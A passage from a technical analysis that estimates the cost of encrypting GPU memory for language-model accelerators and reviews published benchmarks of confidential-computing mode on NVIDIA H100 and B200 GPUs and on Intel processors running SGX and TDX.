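These figures are too high for a modern chip because they come from an old manufacturing process. Xuan and colleagues took the engine from Banerjee's *Energy-efficient protocols and hardware architectures for transport layer security* (2017), a master's thesis about hardware for small connected sensors. They don't say which process the 165-picojoule figure is for. Their own model of area and power assumes 28 nanometers, and the original process may have been older. The H100 uses a process that NVIDIA calls 4N, several generations later. If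 the same circuit needs a fifth of the energy there, the cipher would take about 7 watts on an H100 and 45 watts on Rubin. This is a cautious estimate, since foundries advertise larger savings over the same generations.

GuardNN gives a second estimate, citing a low-power AES engine made in a 28-nanometer process. The engine measures 0.0031 square millimeters and uses 3.85 milliwatts to encrypt 991 megabits per second. Hua and colleagues calculate that 344 of these engines would match the memory bandwidth of Google's first TPU, adding 0.3% to the chip's area and 1.8% to its power. Each engine uses three times as much energy per block as the one in the thesis.

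| | H100, 3.35 TB/s | Rubin, 22 TB/s |
|---|---|---|
| AES engines at 16 bytes per cycle | 140 | 920 |
| Gates | 11 million | 72 million |
| Gates including circuits for tags | 19 million | 127 million |
| Power, figures as published by Xuan and colleagues | 35 W | 227 W |
| Power, corrected to a fifth | 7 W | 45 W |
| Power, GuardNN's engine, corrected to a fifth | 21 W | 137 W |

The row for tags uses a figure from SecureLoop (Lee et al.), which puts three AES-GCM engines at 416,700 gates, or about 139,000 each. AES-GCM both encrypts and authenticates, and the circuits for tags add about three quarters to the area of AES alone. The power figures exclude these circuits. They also exclude the extra AES operation for each tag, but that operation matters only when the blocks are small.

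Encryption would take 1% to 3% of the power of an H100, which draws up to 700 watts, and 2% to 7% of Rubin's roughly 2 kilowatts. A GPU maker would be reluctant to use 100 watts for encryption when that power could go to arithmetic. But counter mode hides nearly all of the cipher's delay, and the area is negligible, so CloakLM's statement that encrypting HBM would add prohibitive overhead to every memory access doesn't hold for encryption alone.

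The statement is more plausible for a GPU that also has to detect old data. A GPU runs whatever program its customer writes, so its hardware can't work out the version numbers by itself the way MgX does. It could store them, as the general-purpose scheme does, but the simulated inference runs took 15% to 28% longer with that scheme. Trusted software could instead supply the versions, as in SoftVN. That would avoid most of the extra time, but the customer would also have to trust the GPU's libraries.

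The cipher takes up a much larger share of a small chip. Lee and colleagues compare their three AES-GCM engines with Eyeriss, a research accelerator for low-power devices, and find that the engines would equal about 35% of its logic gates. A designer can choose a smaller engine, but it uses more energy per block:

| AES engine | Gates | Cycles per block | Energy per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipelined | 78,800 | 1 | 165 pJ |
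| Parallel | 9,200 | 11 | 195 pJ |
| Serial | 3,000 | 336 | 768 pJ |

The phone chip in SeDA's simulation runs at 2.75 gigahertz and reads 10 gigabytes per second. Three of the parallel engines would keep up with that rate, using 27,600 gates and about 0.12 watts before any correction for a newer manufacturing process. If the designer uses less encryption hardware and the cipher becomes the bottleneck, the order in which the chip processes its tiles affects speed. Lee and colleagues report that SecureLoop's schedules ran up to 33% faster than schedules made without regard to encryption.

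### What confidential mode costs on the H100 and B200

Measurements of real GPUs in confidential mode often show small losses, but the H100 and probably the B200 encrypt only their links, not their HBM. Chrapek and colleagues measured Llama 2 on an H100 and found that confidential mode reduced throughput by 4% to 8%. The loss shrank with larger batches and longer inputs.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a server with eight B200s. They ran each model twice on the same machine, once with confidential mode and Intel's TDX switched on and once without. The results range from no measurable loss to more than a third:

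| Model | GPUs | Requests at once | Serving software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 16 to 64 | Standard | 34% to 39% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 8 | Standard | 33% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion weights | 1 | 16 to 64 | Standard | 1.7% to 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | 1 to 32 | Patched | Under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | 4 | 32 | Patched | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | 8 | 32 | Patched | 2.8% to 3.6% |

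One cause of the large losses is the added delay in starting each small program, or kernel, on the GPU. In confidential mode, the processor sends the launch command over an encrypted channel, which raised the time per launch from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. Qwen3.5-9B needed about 185 launches for each step that produces one token per user. The extra launch time adds up to about 2.3 milliseconds per step, which matches the measured increase from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. The number of launches per step stays the same however many users the server handles, so larger batches reduce the added time per token.

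The rule is less accurate for a synthetic test with 181 launches per step, where it predicts 2.2 extra milliseconds but the actual increase was 3.7. Asad and Grunseid also found a higher overhead per launch when all eight GPUs were in confidential mode, and they recommend treating 12 microseconds as a minimum.

Software can avoid most kernel launches by using a CUDA graph, which records many kernels so that the processor can start them with one command. In a synthetic test, confidential mode was 4% slower than ordinary mode with a CUDA graph, but took 2.4 times as long without one.

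The other cause is how each new token returns to the processor. Normally, the serving software copies a token back while the GPU computes the next one. In confidential mode, the copy passes through the encrypted bounce buffer, and the standard software waits for it to finish, leaving the GPU idle. This is why Qwen3-8B lost 39% with 64 requests. Moving the copy to a separate thread solved the problem. Nemotron lost little even with the standard software because its design prevents this overlap even in ordinary mode.

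In Asad and Grunseid's tests, confidential mode raised the energy per token by 29% for Qwen3-8B with 64 requests, from 62 to 80 millijoules. The GPU's power dropped by 21%, from 687 to 543 watts, but it produced 39% fewer tokens per second. With Nemotron, where the speed hardly changed, the energy per token didn't rise. Asad and Grunseid nevertheless conclude that confidential mode doesn't increase energy use, since the GPU drew less power whenever it was slower.

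Encryption slowed copies between processor and GPU from 52 gigabytes per second in ordinary mode to about 10 in one test and 3.5 in another. A single processor core does the encryption for each GPU, and using more threads didn't help. At these speeds, loading 140 gigabytes of weights would take between 14 and 40 seconds instead of less than 3. A server loads the weights only once, but some servers also move the caches of paused conversations to the processor's memory. Restoring a 3.3-gigabyte cache at 10 gigabytes per second makes the user wait a third of a second.

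When a model is spread across several GPUs, the GPUs must also exchange data over NVLink. By 2026, confidential mode worked across several B200s and encrypted this traffic. Simple copies between GPUs lost 11% to 18% of their speed. For the operation that sums partial results from all GPUs, the paper lists a 10% loss, but its measurements, 185 and 156 gigabytes per second, differ by 16%.

The slowdown for MiniMax-M2.7 was smaller when its answers were longer. With 1,024-token prompts on eight GPUs, it fell from 14.4% for 256-token answers to 1.1% for 2,048-token answers. Processing a prompt produces a lot of NVLink traffic at once, and the GPUs have to wait for it. Generating each new token afterward produces very little, and the transfer happens while the GPUs read the weights from memory. Single runs varied by about two percentage points, so the trend is more reliable than any one number.

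Dividing a model differently can avoid some of the traffic. Asad and Grunseid tested a 397-billion-weight Qwen model on eight GPUs without splitting its attention layers, which read the key-value cache. The loss fell from 11% with 4,000-token prompts to 2% with 32,000-token prompts. For MiniMax, whose attention layers were split over pairs of GPUs, the loss rose from 9% to 14.5% over the same range.

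Training exchanges data between GPUs at every step. With encryption, each step took 13% longer for a 41-billion-weight model on eight B200s and 11% longer for a mixture-of-experts model of similar size. When the first model used 8-bit arithmetic, the slowdown from encryption rose to 24%, because the arithmetic became faster while the encrypted exchanges did not. Training can overlap extra memory traffic with computation better than text generation can, but in these tests the slower links still lengthened each step.

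None of these results measures the cost of encrypting memory. Asad and Grunseid write in their introduction that confidential mode keeps weights encrypted in GPU memory, but the encryption costs they report all arise on PCIe, the command channel and NVLink, and they say they did not test security properties. The small losses also don't prove that HBM is unencrypted, because a fast enough cipher without tags would add no traffic and might not show up in a benchmark. The RTX PRO 6000, which encrypts its memory, would be a more useful test, but neither this benchmark nor the one by Chrapek and colleagues includes it.

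### What memory encryption costs on a processor

Intel's server processors encrypt their DRAM, so running a language model on one gives a better idea of the overhead of memory encryption. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 with 7 billion weights on a 32-core Xeon processor, using 1,024-token prompts and 128-token answers. The processor's DDR5 memory has a bandwidth of up to about 300 gigabytes per second, which is 15 times that of SeDA's server chip and about a tenth that of an H100.

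SGX reduced throughput by 4.8% to 6.2% compared with the same processor without protection, and TDX by 5.5% to 10.7%. Part of TDX's loss comes from using a virtual machine, which reduced throughput by 1.8% to 5.4% even without encryption. SGX doesn't need a virtual machine, so its result is a better estimate of the slowdown from memory encryption. That result also includes the time for switching between protected and unprotected code, and encryption alone probably lowered throughput by less than 6%. In tests with five other models of 6 to 8 billion weights, the total overhead ranged from 3.1% to 13.1%.

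TDX's overhead rose to 12–24% when two processors shared the work. The processors encrypt the link between them, which slows every exchange. Intel's drivers also didn't reliably keep data in the memory of the processor that used it, so more data had to cross that link. Llama 2 with 70 billion weights had to run on two processors because it didn't fit in the memory of one.

These processors don't store version numbers, so the measurements don't include replay protection, which caused more than half of the general-purpose scheme's extra time in SeDA's simulation.
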